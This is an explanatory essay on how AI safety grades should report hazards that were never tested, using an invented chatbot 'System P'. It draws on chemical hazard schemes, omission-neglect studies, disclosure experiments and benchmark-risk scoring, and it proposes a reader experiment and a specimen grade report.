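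GreenScreen sets standards for what counts as data, so a cheap test can show that a substance is dangerous but can't earn it a low rating. To rate a substance low for endocrine activity, assessors need negative results on at least five separate ways of interfering with hormones. If any of the five is missing and nothing suspicious has turned up, the hazard usually remains a data gap. Evidence of activity on any one of them is enough for a moderate rating. For damage to organs and nerves, assessors need studies of repeated exposure, and a single-dose study doesn't fill the gap.

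An AI grader could adopt the same asymmetry. If 24 prompts produce ten violations, the grader should count them as good evidence of a problem, but if all 24 responses are safe, it should still mark the category as a gap. Requiring a minimum number of prompts isn't enough by itself, since a developer could write 300 easy ones as readily as 24. The grader also has to choose the prompts, or at least specify how hard they must be.

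### Choosing when the range is wide

A range from D to A may look useless to a school that has to choose a chatbot soon. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

Manski replies that if the range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw a stronger conclusion. A narrower figure would add an assumption the school might not notice, without adding any information about P. Manski also shows that people can make a reasoned choice without settling on one value for the unknown.

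One method he recommends is minimax regret. For each option, the buyer works out the most it could fall short of the best alternative, then picks the option for which that figure is smallest. If the school chooses P and P turns out to be at the bottom of its range, the school loses 84.0 − 61.7 = 22.3 points compared with Q. If it chooses Q and P turns out to be at the top, it loses 95.0 − 84.0 = 11.0 points, so by this method it should choose Q.

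The answer changes if P's missing scores are at least 40. P's lowest overall score is then 75.0, so choosing P risks only 9.0 points, while choosing Q still risks 11.0. The switch comes at a minimum of 34, so the school only has to find out whether P would score at least 34 on both hazards, which is much easier to check than P's exact scores.

This method treats every point as equally important. A buyer who fears one disastrous failure might prefer Q in both cases, because P could still end up nine points worse. Some ranges are also too wide to help. Under the worst-category rule, P's range of 0 to 88 rules out almost nothing, so the graders would do better to publish the four category scores without an overall grade.

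### Where the thresholds come from

Nothing in the data makes 60% the right minimum coverage. Our World in Data uses 80%, and GreenScreen's minimum for Benchmark-2 works out at 67%. Two almost identical systems can fall on either side of any such minimum, so that only one gets a grade.

The width formula makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary. At 60% coverage by weight, the range is 40 points wide and can include all five letters. At 80% it is 20 points wide and includes at most three, and at 90% it includes at most two. Graders can decide how many letters they will allow the range to include and derive the threshold from that. By this measure, a 60% threshold is very lenient. If a grade has six equally weighted categories, one gap reduces coverage to 83%, so a 90% threshold would allow no gaps.

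The rule against giving an A to a system with any gap has a simpler justification. Most readers would take an A to mean that the system did well on every listed hazard, and the graders don't know that about P. But the rule is harsh on a system whose only gap is a minor hazard. GreenScreen's lists of permitted gaps handle this better than a percentage does, because they require data on cancer before they require data on eye irritation. Those lists also depend on judgement, but toxicologists can argue about each item on its merits. Graders should fix both their thresholds and their list of hazards before they see any results.

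### Developers who would rather have no grade

A developer that expects an F is better off with no grade if buyers treat ungraded systems as average. It can avoid a grade by refusing tests until its coverage falls below the minimum. Leapfrog's decision to stop grading hospitals that decline its survey has the same weakness.

GreenScreen can also discourage testing. A manufacturer that suspects its product causes cancer might prefer Benchmark-U to a test that could produce Benchmark-1. Whether avoiding the test helps the manufacturer depends on the buyer's policy. Clean Production Action suggests several goals for companies, including eliminating all Benchmark-1 chemicals and increasing the share of Benchmark-3 and Benchmark-4 chemicals. A Benchmark-U substance is allowed under the first goal but doesn't count toward the second.

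Graders can therefore withhold the letter grade but still list the system by name as ungraded, publish its available category results, and give the lowest overall score consistent with them. A system with three results averaging 92 and three refused tests would be listed as ungraded, with a possible score as low as 46. Unlike Leapfrog's assigned scores, the 46 does not imply that the system failed the refused tests, because it is only the bottom of a stated range.

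Withholding a grade won't discourage developers from refusing tests unless buyers require a grade. If a school district accepts only chatbots graded B or higher, a developer gains nothing by staying ungraded. But if the district bans only those with an F, refusing the tests remains the safest choice for developers who expect the worst results.

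## Whether readers take silence for safety

A school that looks up System P may see only an A and four good scores. The effect of the two missing scores depends on what the school's staff assume about cyber misuse and manipulation. They might not think of those hazards at all, they might guess that P handles them about as well as other chatbots do, or they might suspect the worst. Psychologists and economists have studied which of these responses people tend to have, mostly in judgments of cars, doctors and films.

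### A car that won't start

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that wouldn't start. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 such failures came from each branch, and were told that the named categories probably didn't cover everything (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

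Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The resulting figures would have been those in the last row of the table.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
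| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" with full allowance | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the first pruned tree, the missing branches were worth 39.0 points, and the students assigned only 6.2 of those points (16%) to "all other problems". In the second, they assigned 28% of the missing branches' points to that category. They gave the rest to the branches they could see.

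A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The new finding matters more for safety grades because, if grades work the same way, a shorter list of hazards could make a chatbot seem safer overall.

The researchers also tried the task on professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and put 6.0% under "all other problems". Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and put 21.5% there. Full allowance would have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved 16%, although the groups are too small to be sure of the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew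 more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still didn't adjust fully. A security specialist is therefore more likely than a parent to allow for P's missing cyber misuse score, but may still allow too little.

These figures compare groups with each other, so they don't show which group was closer to the truth. The full tree may also have distorted estimates, by leading students who saw "mischief" on its own branch to give it too much weight. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered replication with 603 Americans, mostly confirmed earlier findings that people's probability estimates shift with how the possibilities are divided. Still, the same problem can't cause both 47% and 14% of delays, so at least one group was badly wrong.

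### Do people trust whoever wrote the list?

The students may have had a good reason for their answers. Someone who draws a diagram of car faults normally includes the main ones, so anything left out is probably minor. A buyer could reason the same way about AILuminate, whose makers presumably thought hard about what to include.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately studied which causes people could think of and how people sorted them.

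- Credibility: people assume that a competent author left out only small things.
- Availability: people find it hard to think of causes that nobody has put in front of them.
- Ambiguity: people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Someone might count a loose cable as a battery problem, for example.

Participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility caused none of the underestimation. Availability was the general cause, and ambiguity contributed when categories overlapped. For a safety grade, this suggests that the author's trustworthiness would make little difference, because readers mostly fail to think of the missing hazard.

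Asking people what might be missing can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who listed more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who listed fewer. They found it hard to produce a long list, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while experts relied more on the causes they recalled. Asking a parent to name ten hazards that a chatbot's grade leaves out could therefore make the parent less worried.

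### Which prompts help

David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and other consumer researchers call this wider tendency omission neglect. *Omission Neglect in Consumer Psychology* gives several reasons for it. Missing facts rarely stand out, and people who judge one product at a time have nothing to compare it with. The facts people see can also keep them from thinking about the missing ones. People also base their first judgment on what they have seen and adjust it too little for what is missing. All of this could happen to someone who looks at P's four scores.

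One possible remedy is to have people estimate the missing fact before they judge a product. According to a summary by Sah and Read in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006) found in *Debiasing omission neglect* that people who did so gave more moderate evaluations. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that thinking in concrete terms made people more sensitive to missing information, whether the missing feature was major or minor.

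Comparison looks like a more dependable way to help people notice missing information. Gurney and Loewenstein (2017) concluded from a series of studies that people notice a gap when they can see complete alternatives at the same time, and that subtle hints aren't enough. They also had participants act as the seller first, but even those who had just withheld information were no more likely to recognize what someone else's silence implied.

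### A doctor with one rating missing

Sah and Read ran the experiments closest to a safety grade, using doctors' profiles. In the first, 493 people recruited online imagined they were looking for a doctor. Every doctor in the city had patient ratings from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including trustworthiness and bedside manner, and the city averages ran from 78 to 85. Participants saw four of Dr. Y's ratings and guessed the fifth. The researchers gave each of three groups a different explanation for the missing rating.

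| Explanation for the gap | Average guess at the missing rating | Competence, credibility and integrity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| "We randomly removed" it | 77.0 | 5.10 |
| Dr. Y "did not provide" it | 75.9 | 5.11 |
| Dr. Y "refused to provide" it | 70.4 | 4.48 |

The first two groups differed by no more than chance would explain, although a decision not to provide a rating, unlike a random deletion, might reveal something about the doctor. The word "refused" lowered the average guess for Dr. Y by about six points, but people still didn't come close to assuming the worst. The guesses in that group also varied much more. Sah and Read suggest that some participants reacted to the refusal while others ignored it, so few of them may have guessed near the average of 70.4.

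A refusal did the most damage when it concerned trustworthiness but made no clear difference when it concerned availability, perhaps because a doctor who is hard to book may be popular.

In the second experiment, 1,104 people saw a profile of Dr. Green and rated how likely they were to choose the doctor, from 0 to 100. They knew that doctors received ratings on five qualities. In some profiles, Dr. Green had withheld the trustworthiness rating, and its row was either missing, empty, or marked "did not provide" or "refused to provide". A comparison group saw a published rating of 99, 75 or 52, in a region where ratings ranged from 51 to 99.

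People were about as likely to choose Dr. Green when the row was absent as when the box was empty. Both groups answered much like people who saw the middling rating of 75. "Did not provide" lowered the likelihood, and "refused" lowered it further, to 49. The likelihood was only 35 when Dr. Green published a rating of 52, almost the worst in the region, so an untrustworthy doctor would do better to refuse openly than to publish.

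Half of the participants who saw a doctor with a missing rating estimated that rating before deciding how likely they were to choose the doctor. Sah and Read expected this to make them more cautious, as it had in Kardes and colleagues' study, but the difference could have been due to chance. Asking people to estimate missing information first may therefore help with some products and not others.

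Readers gave similar answers when the box was empty and when the row was absent, which should worry graders. Printing "cyber misuse" with a blank beside it shows the gap, but readers may treat P just as they would if the row weren't there.

Dr. Y and Dr. Green are fictional, so nobody can check the participants' guesses against a true rating. Sah and Read call the participants charitable but accept that charity isn't always a mistake. If many good doctors also leave out ratings, assuming the worst would be unfair to them. To show that people judge silence too kindly, researchers need cases in which they know the information that was left out.

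### Silence in a game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, created such cases in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Many receivers weren't sceptical enough. They acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was mainly to believe that silent senders had better information than they really did. A grader could correct such a belief by publishing how silent developers usually turn out to score, if anyone had that information.

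Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to receivers who don't get repeated feedback. In a 1989 bidding game by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, which Sah and Read summarise, buyers began to assume the worst about undisclosed quality only after several rounds, which suggests that they learned from feedback. Chatbot buyers seldom get such feedback. They may never learn P's score for manipulation, and any harm from manipulation might not be traceable to the chatbot.

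### Films that critics couldn't see

Film releases offer a similar test outside the laboratory. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they don't, which the trade calls a cold opening. If audiences reasoned as the theory of full disclosure predicts, they would take missing reviews as a sign of a very bad film, and a studio would gain nothing by withholding the film from critics.

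Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, collected data on all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas from 2000 to 2009. Critics later ranked the films that studios had not shown them before release 32 percentile points below the others on average, so for these films a lack of early reviews was a sign of lower quality.

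Cold-opened films earned less in total than other films, as expected of weaker films with smaller budgets. The researchers therefore compared them with films of similar quality, budget, advertising, genre and number of cinemas. The table shows their regression results as percentages.

| Period | Films opened cold | Extra revenue, opening weekend | Extra revenue, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 43 of 778 | 6% (not significant) | 13% (not significant) |
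| 2006 to 2009 | 93 of 525 | 35% | 47% |
| Whole decade | 136 of 1,303 | 23% | 34% |

The counts leave out films whose budgets the researchers didn't have. Their companion article, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), puts the premium at 10% to 30%.

Brown and colleagues explained the premium with a model in which people reason to different depths. The simplest moviegoers think studios withhold films from critics at random, so they expect a cold-opened film to be average. A studio that anticipates this withholds every below-average film, and more sophisticated moviegoers anticipate that. The model fitted the data better than one in which everybody reasons perfectly. Studios used cold openings much more often after 2005, and may have been learning that audiences didn't punish them.

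Brown and colleagues warn that the premium may not be causal. An acclaimed film probably wouldn't earn more if its studio hid it from critics, and studios may choose cold openings for the kinds of film that benefit. They also find that the premium is larger for total revenue than for the first weekend, even though reviews of cold-opened films appear by the Monday after release. If missing reviews were the whole explanation, the premium should shrink once reviews appear. Perhaps these films appeal to people who don't read reviews.

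Audience ratings are better evidence that people expected too much. Relative to critics' scores, audiences rated cold-opened films systematically lower than other films, as they would if the films had disappointed them.

Food companies also behave as though buyers don't judge missing information harshly. In a study of salad dressings by Alan Mathios, which Sah and Read cite, nearly all low-fat dressings disclosed their fat content, compared with about 60% of those with intermediate fat and 20% of those with high fat. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the makers of intermediate dressings would have had good reason to disclose the fat content.

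### When people do hold a gap against someone

Other studies find that people dislike missing information. *Filling in the blanks* (2008) describes research by Kunter Gunasti and William Ross on shoppers who lack information about a product. Someone comparing phone plans, for example, may leave without choosing one if a plan's coverage area is unknown. Gunasti and Ross suggest that sellers can lose fewer customers by prompting shoppers to infer the missing fact.

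This complicates the advice to have people estimate a missing score. Making an estimate can alert people who hadn't noticed that the score was missing, but those who had noticed and were hesitating could be reassured by their own guess and drop a justified doubt.

People can be even harsher about personal secrets. Sah and Read summarise a 2016 laboratory study by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton in which participants assumed the worst when they learned that someone had picked "choose not to answer" in response to questions about sensitive matters, such as cheating on a tax return. Sah and Read found the same reaction to doctors only when the profile made the refusal very obvious and participants saw several doctors side by side.

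Readers can also be wrong to assume the worst. The American Economic Association's *When less is more* (2018) discusses restaurants that don't post their hygiene grades. Even a five-star restaurant with a good inspection score may choose not to display it, so a passer-by who concludes that the restaurant is ashamed of its grade might be mistaken.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly vary with how visible the gap is and whether readers can tell it was deliberate. The table applies them to different ways P's missing score could appear.

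| How the gap appears on P's grade | Closest experimental case | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard isn't listed | Pruned fault tree; doctor's profile with no trustworthiness row | Allowed too little for the missing causes; treated the doctor as about average |
| The hazard is listed with a blank | Empty box | Much the same as for the missing row |
| "The developer did not provide this result" | "Did not provide" | Marked the doctor down somewhat in one experiment, but not clearly in the other |
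| "The developer refused to provide this result" | "Refused to provide" | Marked the doctor down more, but less than for a published bad rating |
| The same refusal beside complete rivals | Several profiles side by side | Assumed the worst |

Whether a gap is visible depends on what readers look at. Hardly anyone who looked up the five Florida hospitals opened Leapfrog's methodology document, so a gap that a grader explains only in such a document belongs in the first row for most readers.

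The last two rows raise a problem of fairness. P's graders don't know why its results are missing, so "refused" could be false. If the testers ran out of time, that word would make readers more cautious for an invented reason and turn them against a developer that had done nothing wrong.

None of these experiments used an AI safety grade, so their results may not apply to one. Most people can think of a flat battery without help, but far fewer could name manipulation as a chatbot hazard, so readers may be even less likely to notice when a grade leaves it out. On the other hand, some buyers of AI systems are specialists who often compare several products, which may help them notice. In Emmerson and colleagues' survey, fewer than half of the volunteers said they understood what the dashboard's score did not represent, but the survey didn't test what they would assume about a hazard with no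 result.

### An experiment with System P's grade

Researchers could test this directly by giving different people different versions of P's grade. *The Impact of Customer Loyalty and Restaurant Sanitation Grades on Revisit Intention* (Mattila, Yang and Kim, 2017) is a partial precedent. It compared restaurant hygiene grades of A, B, C and "pending" in New York. For P, five versions would be enough.

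| Version | What readers see about cyber misuse and manipulation | Overall grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | Nothing | A (92.5) |
| Marked gap | "Not tested" beside each | A (92.5) |
| Marked gap with a range | "Not tested", and a note that full results could give any grade from D to A | A (92.5) |
| Good results | Scores of 92 and 93 | A (92.5) |
| Bad results | Scores of 35 and 35 | C (73.3) |

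All five versions have P's real scores for self-harm, privacy, hate and weapons. The two sets of invented results serve as comparisons for the gaps, much as the published ratings of 99, 75 and 52 did for Dr. Green.

Each participant would see one version and answer four questions in this order:

1. How likely would you be to choose this chatbot for a school, from 0 to 100?
2. How safe is it on each of these six hazards, from 0 to 100?
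3. What are the lowest and highest scores it could plausibly have for cyber misuse and for manipulation?
4. Which hazards did the graders test?

The choice has to come first because the second question names the missing hazards and would alert readers in the hidden-gap group.

The most important comparison is between the hidden gap and the good results. If both groups rate P as equally safe on cyber misuse, omitting the scores helped P as much as a score of 92. Comparing the marked gap with the hidden one would show whether "not tested" works better than the empty box did for Dr. Green. Comparing the two marked versions would show what the range adds. Comparing the hidden gap with the bad results would show how much a developer with two scores of 35 gains with readers by withholding them.

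Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence, because it becomes easier to imagine. In their example, scientists who raised remote dangers of early genetic engineering soon regretted it. Printing "manipulation: not tested" might likewise worry readers just by mentioning manipulation. The version with good results mentions it too, so any extra worry in the marked-gap group would come from the missing test.

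The third question needs care because people are overconfident about ranges. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave limits they were 98% sure of, the true value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time. The widths of participants' ranges are therefore unreliable in themselves, but researchers can compare them between groups. Readers who know that nobody tested P for manipulation should give a wider range than readers who saw a score of 93. If they don't, they are no less certain for having read "not tested".

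The study would be affordable. Sah and Read's participants varied by about 25 points (one standard deviation) in how likely they were to choose a doctor. With that much variation, researchers would need about 285 people for each of the five versions, or 1,425 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, after allowing for the four planned comparisons. A refusal made participants less likely to choose Dr. Y by about that much. The margin of error on each difference would be about 4 points, so a result near zero would also be evidence that two versions have much the same effect.

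The results would be more useful if some participants saw Q's complete B beside P's grade. Side-by-side comparison had the strongest effect in the earlier work, and here it would show readers two rows for Q that are missing from P's hidden-gap version. Some might notice the missing rows and choose Q, but others might just prefer an A to a B, in which case the comparison would help the system with the gaps. The researchers should also recruit some people who buy software for schools or companies, since the mechanics did somewhat better than the students.

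The second addition would provide a right answer to check guesses against. P is invented, so nobody can say whether a reader who guesses 70 for manipulation is too generous. Researchers could use real chatbots that have results in every category, hide one result and pay participants according to how close their guesses come to it. In half of the cases they would pick the hidden category at random, and in the other half they would hide the chatbot's worst result, as a developer might. Readers who were told how the category was chosen and still guessed equally high in both cases would be taking silence for safety despite having a reason not to.

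## Stating on the report what was not tested

In Sah and Read's experiments, people treated an empty box for a doctor's rating much as they treated a missing row. P's graders therefore can't rely on readers to notice two blanks. They need a scope statement, which is text beside the grade that lists what the testers did and did not test.

The label "not tested" may be false, because P's developer could have run the test privately. Other common ways to show a gap are more ambiguous.

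| What readers see for cyber misuse | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| No row | The graders thought the hazard unimportant, had no result for it or never considered it |
| An empty or grey cell | There is no result, the result is late or the page has an error |
| A dash | There is no result, the score is zero or nothing has changed since the last edition |
| "N/A" | Not applicable, not available or not assessed |
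| 0 | P failed every test, or there is no result |
| "Not tested" | Nobody ran the test, or only the graders didn't |
| "No result: the developer did not reply to our question" | P's score could be anything |

"N/A" is probably the worst of these for a serious hazard. A reader who takes it as "not applicable" will conclude that P can't help with cyber-attacks, when the graders only meant that they had no score. A key at the bottom of the page can explain a dash or a grey cell, but it is lost when someone copies the table into a slide.

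### "Not classified" and "classification not possible"

Chemical regulators have standard wording for hazards that were not tested. Under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international scheme for classifying and labelling hazardous chemicals, each hazardous chemical comes with a safety data sheet for the people who work with it. The United Nations (2024) tells companies to leave no blanks on these sheets. They should always list the same ten health hazards, including cancer and skin irritation, and state where they have no data. If they report that a hazard doesn't exist, they should make clear whether tests came back negative or nobody had any information.

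The guidance also rules out "not applicable" and "not relevant" for health effects because the phrases cause confusion. It allows "not applicable" for physical properties, where a reader can easily check the reason. For example, a gas has no melting point to report.

Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) publishes the Japanese government's classifications of about 3,000 substances. NITE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define three phrases for a hazard with no category:

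- "Not classified": there was enough information, and the substance didn't meet the criteria for any category. Assessors also use this phrase when the evidence wasn't clear enough to assign one.
- "Classification not possible": assessors searched and found no data, or too little.
- "Not applicable": the hazard can't arise, because the substance has the wrong physical state or chemical structure.

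For one liquid, NITE lists "Classification not possible" for poisoning through the skin, because data are lacking, and "Not applicable" for poisoning by inhaled gas, because the substance isn't a gas. The UN discourages the phrase "Not applicable" on data sheets, but the printed reason makes its meaning clear here.

Another entry shows how to report an undertested category. Guinea pigs had shown no allergic reaction to a substance in a skin test, but the assessors didn't know how the test was done. NITE therefore lists skin sensitisation as "Classification not possible" and mentions the negative test in the explanation. An AI grader with 24 safe responses out of 24 could likewise withhold a grade for the category and report that result in the explanation.

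The Japanese system also has flaws. "Not classified" covers both a clean result and a doubtful one. In fiscal year 2019 the ministries sometimes printed an asterisk that could stand for any of the three phrases, so readers had to look up the explanation, which wasn't always available in English. When the ministries re-examine only some of a substance's hazards, they put a dash in the table beside the others, whose earlier classifications still stand. Someone who reads that dash as "no hazard" could overlook an earlier finding that the substance causes cancer.

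The label on a container also usually doesn't show whether a substance has no hazard or just no data. Companies choose warning symbols according to a substance's classification, so a substance that nobody could classify for cancer has no cancer symbol, just like one that tests have cleared. People have to read the data sheet to tell the two apart.

### A low hazard score with no data beside it

The Environmental Working Group (EWG), an American nonprofit, runs Skin Deep, a public database of cosmetics. The database gives each ingredient and product a hazard score from 1 (lowest) to 10 and shows beside it how much data is available, from "None" through "Limited", "Fair" and "Good" to "Robust". EWG advises shoppers to look for a low hazard score and at least fair data.

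An ingredient can have a reassuring green score of 1 next to "Data: None". Cosmetic chemists have criticised EWG for this. A widely studied ingredient's score rises as findings of possible harm accumulate, many of them at doses far above those in cosmetics, while a plant extract that nobody has studied keeps its 1. A shopper who follows the scores could therefore swap a well-understood preservative for something about which almost nothing is known.

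EWG shows a word for data availability beside its coloured hazard number, which is more than most safety grades disclose. But shoppers have to combine the two ratings themselves, and the number is much easier to use than the word. GreenScreen's assessors, by contrast, have to lower a chemical's score when too much data is missing. P's graders would repeat EWG's mistake if they printed a green A above "Coverage: 67%".

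### BenchRisk and claims that are too broad

A scope statement should also stop people from assuming that a benchmark covers more than it does. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (October 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a system that scores benchmarks partly on whether they prevent this assumption. Based on a review of the public documents of 26 benchmarks, the paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 remedies.

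Each way of misleading users has a severity between 0 and 1, and the team assumes it will happen unless the benchmark's makers have done something about it. One of the 57 is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which makes it easy to tune a system to the test. The team rated its severity at 0.8. MLCommons doesn't allow testing on demand for AILuminate, and the team judged this reduces the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. The team adds up the points in each of five dimensions and rescales the totals so that 100 means the makers have dealt with every known risk.

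The table compares AILuminate with its trial version and with the average of all 26 benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Dimension | What it concerns | v0.5 | AILuminate v1.0 | Average of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Whether results stay reliable over time | 21 | 75 | 12 |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the tests cover what users think they cover | 48 | 51 | 40 |
| Correctness | Whether something biases the scores | 34 | 77 | 46 |
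| Intelligibility | Whether users understand the results | 66 | 86 | 48 |
| Consistency | Whether scores vary too much by chance | 36 | 81 | 54 |

Comprehensiveness is the second-weakest dimension on average, and no benchmark scores above 59 on it. It is also AILuminate's weakest dimension. MLCommons went from testing seven hazard categories in v0.5 to twelve in v1.0, but its score rose by only three points.

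BenchRisk gives points for remedies, and one remedy is to claim less, so AILuminate's score of 51 is not a percentage of anything covered. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests only whether a model produces toxic text, shares the top score of 59, while AIR-Bench, with 314 risk categories, gets 43. The BenchRisk team points out that any benchmark could score well by limiting its stated scope to what its prompts cover. However, 16 of the 26 benchmarks did nothing to guard against defining their task too broadly to cover. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that only about a third of safety benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

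Six of the eleven people behind BenchRisk also contributed to the AILuminate paper, and three of the scored benchmarks (AILuminate, v0.5 and the social-bias test BBQ) share at least one author with BenchRisk. AILuminate came first with an average of 74, and the runner-up averaged 61. The team acknowledges that starting its list from MLCommons' own benchmarks probably favours the ones it scored early.

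AILuminate's first place therefore isn't strong evidence that it is the most reliable benchmark. Its 51 for comprehensiveness is easier to believe, because people with ties to a benchmark have little reason to mark it down. Small differences between scores mean little, since when five of the team scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies. The team also plans to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without providing evidence, which would make future scores harder to trust.

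### What AILuminate's makers recorded about themselves

Ghosh and colleagues published AILuminate's answers to an early version of the same list. On comprehensiveness, they ask whether "a reasonable person relying on the benchmark" would believe that it covers something it doesn't. This test is demanding because it depends on what people believe after seeing the grade, so a correct list of exclusions somewhere in a technical paper isn't enough to pass it.

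The questionnaire records whether MLCommons had adopted each remedy for v1.0. These entries are relevant to scope.

| How users could be misled | Remedy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| They misunderstand the benchmark's scope | Display prominently what they should and shouldn't rely on it for | Yes |
| Separate prompts can't reveal harms that show up only across many responses | State this limitation | Yes |
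| The same | Write sets of linked prompts that can reveal such harms | No |
| The task is too broad to cover | State prominently that coverage is low | No |
| The prompts don't resemble real use | Collect prompts from deployed systems, from users in realistic trials or from the wider community | No, for all three |
| Real use differs from the test | Compare the two and publish the differences | No |

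MLCommons recorded that it displayed the scope prominently but did not state prominently that coverage was low. Even if a page correctly lists twelve hazards and single prompts as its scope, a reader may assume that each hazard was tested thoroughly. But 1,000 prompts are a tiny sample of what people might ask about weapons or self-harm. A good scope statement describes both what was tested and how thoroughly.

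Some of the answers have good reasons behind them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that privacy rules make it almost impossible to use real people's harmful requests as test prompts. The answers also describe v1.0, and MLCommons may have adopted more remedies since. (The form dates every entry to January 2015, presumably a slip for 2025.)

### What the EU requires of ESG raters

Most graders can choose how much to disclose, but companies that sell ESG ratings in the EU have had less choice since July 2026. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 requires them to publish an overview of their methods and data sources, including any limitations and how they estimate unavailable data. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, they have to publish the weight of each. They also have to name the topics they cover and state whether these match the topics in the EU's sustainability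 reporting standards. Paying users and the rated companies get more detail.

The rule on topics may be the most useful, because it makes raters compare their lists with one they didn't write. In Berg and colleagues' study, differences in coverage caused much more disagreement than differences in weights. The regulation lets raters choose their method, so they can still fill gaps with an industry average as long as they disclose it.

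These duties mainly concern a rater's general method. An investor can learn that an agency estimates missing data without learning which of a particular company's scores are estimates. If P's graders disclosed only that they "estimate missing results from similar systems", a school would not know that this applied to two of P's six scores and none of Q's. Each system's own report therefore has to show which results are missing.

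### A specimen report for System P

The specimen applies the earlier cap on grades with gaps and the 60% minimum coverage, measured by count. P, the dates and the version number are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | P, version 2.1, with its standard settings. Report issued 1 December 2026 |
| Grade | B (4 of 6 hazards measured). Capped because of missing results |
| Possible grades | D to A (61.7 to 95.0), depending on the missing results |
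| Coverage | 4 of 6 listed hazards (67%). 3 of 6 tested with at least 300 prompts |
| Self-harm | 96 (1,000 prompts) |
| Privacy | 92 (1,000 prompts) |
| Hate | 88 (1,000 prompts) |
| Weapons | 94 (24 prompts, too few for a firm conclusion) |
| Cyber misuse | No result. Reason unknown: the developer did not reply by 14 November |
| Manipulation | No result. Reason unknown: the developer did not reply by 14 November |
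| Kind of test | Single written prompts. No long conversations, images or use of tools |
| Not on our list | Other hazards, including loss of control and child sexual exploitation |

**System.** The United Nations wants the date of issue to be "very apparent" on a chemical's data sheet, and AI systems change faster than chemicals. Ghosh and colleagues require anyone who advertises an AILuminate result to state the benchmark version and to label results from older versions as obsolete. They also treat a system as untested if someone adds new standing instructions after the test. P's grade likewise applies only to version 2.1 with the settings the testers used.

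P would get an A without the cap. The count in brackets is part of the grade. Q's grade would be "B (6 of 6 hazards measured)", so readers can see that the two Bs rest on different amounts of evidence. GreenScreen's DG mark serves the same purpose for chemicals.

The graders calculate the range of possible grades by counting the missing results first as 0 and then as 100. Both calculations include the 94 for weapons, although it rests on only 24 prompts. If the graders also counted the weapons result as missing, the range would widen to 46.0 to 96.0, or F to A. They should choose one rule for all systems before they see any results.

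**Coverage.** The second figure counts only the results with enough prompts behind them, so a handful of easy prompts can't raise it.

Every system's report lists the same six hazards in the same order, so a buyer who puts P's report next to Q's will see Q's scores of 78 and 72 beside P's two gaps. "No result" is true whatever the reason for the gap. The graders can't show that anyone refused, only that they asked a question and got no reply. The developer can have the wording changed by replying, which gives it a small reason to reply.

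The "Kind of test" line is meant to stop readers from taking the self-harm score of 96 as evidence of how P behaves with a teenager who talks to it every night for a month.

The graders found the two hazards under "Not on our list" by comparing their taxonomy with the EU's Code of Practice and with AILuminate. That line will always be incomplete, and the word "including" makes this clear.

### The objection that people read only the letter

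A sceptic could say that hardly anyone will read twelve lines, just as hardly anyone opened Leapfrog's explanation of its method. A school in a hurry may read only P's B grade. Longer statements could even do harm. The United Nations mentions research suggesting that too much hazard information on a label can distract consumers, and some evidence that warnings focused on the most likely injuries protect them better.

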